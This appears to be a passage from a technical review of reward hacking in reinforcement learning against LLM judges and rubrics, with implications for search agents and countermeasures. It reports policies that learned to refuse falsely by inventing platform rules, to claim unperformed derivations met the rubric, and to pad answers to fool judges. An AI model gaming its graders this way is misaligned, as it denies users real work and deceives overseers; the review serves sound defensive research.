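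| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with a rubric for each instruction | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.10 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 85.94 | Became very high |
| 8 billion, reasoning | 89.34 | Became very high |

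A judge's agreement score on the fixed test hardly predicts how training against it turns out. The two 4-billion-parameter judges scored less than a point apart but produced opposite results, and the judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but still led to reward hacking. Using a larger judge without reasoning only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

The policies' outputs show that the reasoning judges are not the solution they appear to be. Liu and colleagues inspected outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. One instruction asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it. It then wrote a marker to suggest that its response had ended, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues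 read more than 100 examples, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them.

gpt-oss-120b gave these refusals high scores. It continued to do so after Liu and colleagues rewrote its prompt to warn against this trick. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and well above Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs did even better, reaching 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had learned to add requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 treated them as the user's.

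A plausible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool gpt-oss-120b. A judge that only predicts scores has different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b can detect when a policy exploits them. If this explanation is right, gpt-oss-120b was not an independent check on these policies. GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer, so its failure doesn't show that an unrelated judge would also have failed. The result still matters for search agents because CW-GRPO uses gpt-oss-120b to grade search rounds.

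### Weak judges and rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) studied training against a judge that grades answers by a rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers by the same rubrics but never supplied the reward.

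Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept. They defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–83% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
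| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what GPT-4o-mini newly rewarded was missing, according to the panel. This share could rise simply because real improvements become rarer, but the results on HealthBench's own questions also suggest that the policy was exploiting its judge. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the smaller one did.

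GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 wrong acceptances, and the descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. For a report on hydrogen buses, they would look like this:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion | 36.0% | The report should compare the cost of hydrogen and battery buses but gives only the cost of hydrogen |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The report should explain why the city ended its trial but only implies a reason |
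| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The report should give refuelling times but only discusses refuelling in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. The policy evidently exploited the same weaknesses more often, so a developer can look for these errors in a calibration set before training starts.

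In August, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported the same divergence with a different policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the held-out judge. The evaluation used benchmarks separate from the training questions. On medical questions, the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%, while the score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. On scientific questions, the score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak.

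The growing gap means that at least one judge's errors changed as the policy changed, because a judge that was always stricter by the same amount would produce a constant gap. Yang and colleagues looked at the answers to find out which judge was wrong. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and lists of placeholders, which suggests that it was GPT-4o-mini.

### When the rubric leaves something out

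A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b with the model it started from. When the panel of three models graded by the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged the answers without rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

On scales from 1 to 7, the judges without rubrics gave the trained model 1.07 points more for completeness. They gave it 0.85 less for factual correctness, 1.10 less for relevance and 2.91 less for conciseness. The rubrics explain much of this pattern, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% required the judge to verify a claim or penalise a fault. Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph can earn points and rarely loses any, even if half of the paragraph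 is wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics and train again, so their results show that these changes occurred together, but not that the missing criteria caused them. Judges without rubrics may also give too much weight to brevity. This policy's score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, rose throughout training. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight is on criteria that check whether something is present, so it may favour long answers for the same reason.

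*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether generated rubrics reward dishonest answers more than an honest one when the evidence can't answer the question. In one task, the supplied excerpts contain no trials on preventing infection and give no probability of prevention, and an honest answer has to say so. If the rubric gives credit for a figure, the policy can get a higher reward by inventing one. When its searches fail, a search agent faces the same choice between inventing an answer and admitting that it didn't find one.

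### Claiming to meet the rubric

A policy can also earn the reward by claiming to have done the work. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) reports an extreme case. A 32-billion-parameter teacher was shown the rubric and told to maximise the score when it wrote answers to scientific questions. A smaller Qwen2.5 model learned from these answers and was then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

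One question asked the policy to derive a probability distribution from physics. The policy gave no derivation, but wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge awarded full marks. Another policy's response, which included formulas, got 0.648.

After 600 training steps, a keyword search found such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses. Wang, Shi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B grade these again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The average score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. This lowered the average to 0.40.

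Most of the fall therefore came from the new instructions and the demand for quotations, and little came from the final check. The same judge could recognise most of the empty claims when prompted to look for them. However, Wang, Shi and colleagues used this stricter grading to measure the problem and didn't train a policy against it. The fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' study persisted after a similar change to the prompt.

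The exploit also changed when the teacher's instructions did. In another run, the teacher had to write a complete answer and was not told to maximise its score, and the policy learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and scored 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered this run's average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

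Preparing the student differently before reinforcement learning nearly avoided the problem. The student wrote its own answers instead of copying the teacher's, and the teacher, which had access to the rubric, supplied its probabilities for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading lowered the average from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge was equally easy to fool in both runs. This fits the results with planted biases, because training has little chance to reward false claims when the policy rarely makes them.

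### What this predicts for judges of documents

None of these training experiments involved search. The policies answered from memory, and the judges graded what they wrote.

Search agents have shown related failures. DR Tulu's training needed criteria against copying retrieved text, DeepResearcher continued as if an emptied search result had been useful, and QuarkMedSearch's policy gave hasty, wrong answers to get its format reward. The closest evidence on document judges is Clarke and Dietz's simulation with UMBRELA's grades, which involved no training. The rest of the argument is inferred from experiments on written answers.

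An agent that returns only documents can still learn which queries bring up pages that the judge overrates, even though it can't add text praising itself. Suppose a criterion requires refuelling times for hydrogen buses. If the judge accepts loose matches, broad overviews of the buses will score as well as the page that gives the times, and they are easier to find. If the judge gives full credit for meeting half of a criterion, the agent gets no extra reward for finding the other half. If a confident tone raises the grade, adding "complete guide" to every query may increase the reward more than working out what information is missing.

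The corpus limits how far this can go, because a 2018 copy of Wikipedia contains a limited number of misleading passages and the agent can't add more. The open web is less safe, because the author of a page can address a judge directly, much as the Llama policy did with its invented rules.

Errors that affect only one question, such as counting batteries as electronic devices, probably do little harm if the policy sees each question once or twice. They could matter in a long training run on a small set of questions.

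In SLATE and CW-GRPO, the judge sees the policy's reasoning as well as its queries or results, so the policy could learn to write reasoning that claims progress. A document judge doesn't need to see the reasoning. A program can fetch the documents by their identifiers and give the judge only the question and the documents, so that the policy can influence the grade only through what it finds.

### Countermeasures and their cost

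A stronger training judge is the most direct remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b cut wrong acceptances about sevenfold. But a stronger judge costs more to run on every attempt in every training step, and it doesn't help with faults that the rubric omits.

A held-out judge can cost less to run than the training judge, even at a higher price per token, because it grades only a sample. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Suppose a run makes 1,024 attempts per step, all graded by the cheaper model, and the more expensive one grades 300 outputs every 25 steps. Over those 25 steps, the training judge makes 25,600 judgments. The 300 held-out judgments cost as much as 6,000 of these, which adds about 23% to the cost of judging. The held-out judge should come from a different developer and should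 not have supplied labels or reasoning to the training judge. It should also sometimes grade without the rubric, since otherwise it has the same gaps as the training judge.

Requiring quotations, as Chroma did when building its training data, works best against empty claims and less well against loose matches. For a search agent, the quotations should come from the retrieved documents, because a quotation from the agent's own report may only repeat an unsupported claim.

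Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit with Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge scores all attempts at a question against the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. A template that satisfies the criterion "well organised" earns reward for it only in the steps that include that criterion. The method needs no additional judge calls.

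Leaving out criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved the held-out scores further.

These are the held-out judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, in per cent:

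| Criteria left out | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the scientific questions, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a score ten points higher than training longer with dropout. Picking the best of many measurements overstates the ordinary run's score a little, but hardly by ten points. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller medical differences are uncertain.

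Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the attempts did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0 against 28.2 on medicine). This single result is a reason for caution about DR Tulu's rule, which keeps the added criteria whose marks vary most. DR Tulu also writes new criteria in response to what the policy does, which should help keep the rubric from going stale but requires another model call for every group of attempts. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training begins, so that the policy cannot exploit them. Adding criteria later can complement these repairs, because nobody can foresee every fault.

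Averaging several judges is another option, but it multiplies the cost of every judgment and leaves their shared biases in place.

Early stopping needs a signal that shows when to stop, and the training score doesn't provide one. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric *C* in the policy's prompt, let it answer, and compare the probability of that answer with and without the rubric:

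$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. The value is normally negative. If it moves towards zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising to the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Each check uses 3,000 answers from the policy, ten for each of 300 questions. The measure is promising for written answers, but a search agent's trajectories also contain retrieved text, which would have to be excluded from the calculation.

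None of these measures replaces reading the outputs. In Liu and colleagues' study, the score from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, so early stopping based on it would have let training continue. People found the fake refusals by reading the outputs. A useful audit compares high-scoring outputs from early and late in training, because a phrase that looks harmless in one answer is suspicious if it appears in most answers.

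A model can do part of this work. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, compares early and late outputs, forms a guess about the exploit and tests it. The agent found all six planted biases, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six. Planted biases are easier to describe than real ones, so people should still check a sample.

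### Warning signs in the training curves

Some symptoms appear in quantities that a training run can record anyway. Each can also have a harmless cause:

| Sign | Observed case | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's falls | The gap grew from 29 to 44 points in Yang and colleagues' medical run | The held-out judge misreads a new style |
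| Many groups in which every attempt gets full marks | 41% of groups after 600 steps in Wang, Shi and colleagues' run | The questions have become too easy |
| A sudden rise after a long slow period | After 700 to 1,000 steps with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges | The policy has learned a useful skill |
| Answers reach the length limit | Every late answer in Yang and colleagues' science run | The questions need long answers |
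| The policy's word choice becomes more predictable (lower entropy) | 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it in Yang and colleagues' science runs | The policy has settled on a good method |
| More sentences describe the answer instead of giving it | 75% of responses in Wang, Shi and colleagues' run | The user asked for a summary of the method |

Groups with full marks deserve particular attention, because a small term for length or format can take over there.

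A developer training a search agent could also track how many documents each attempt returns, how many accepted documents come from the same few sites, and how often the agent adds the same words to its queries. A rising grade with no change in accuracy on questions with known answers would be the clearest reason to stop and read the documents.
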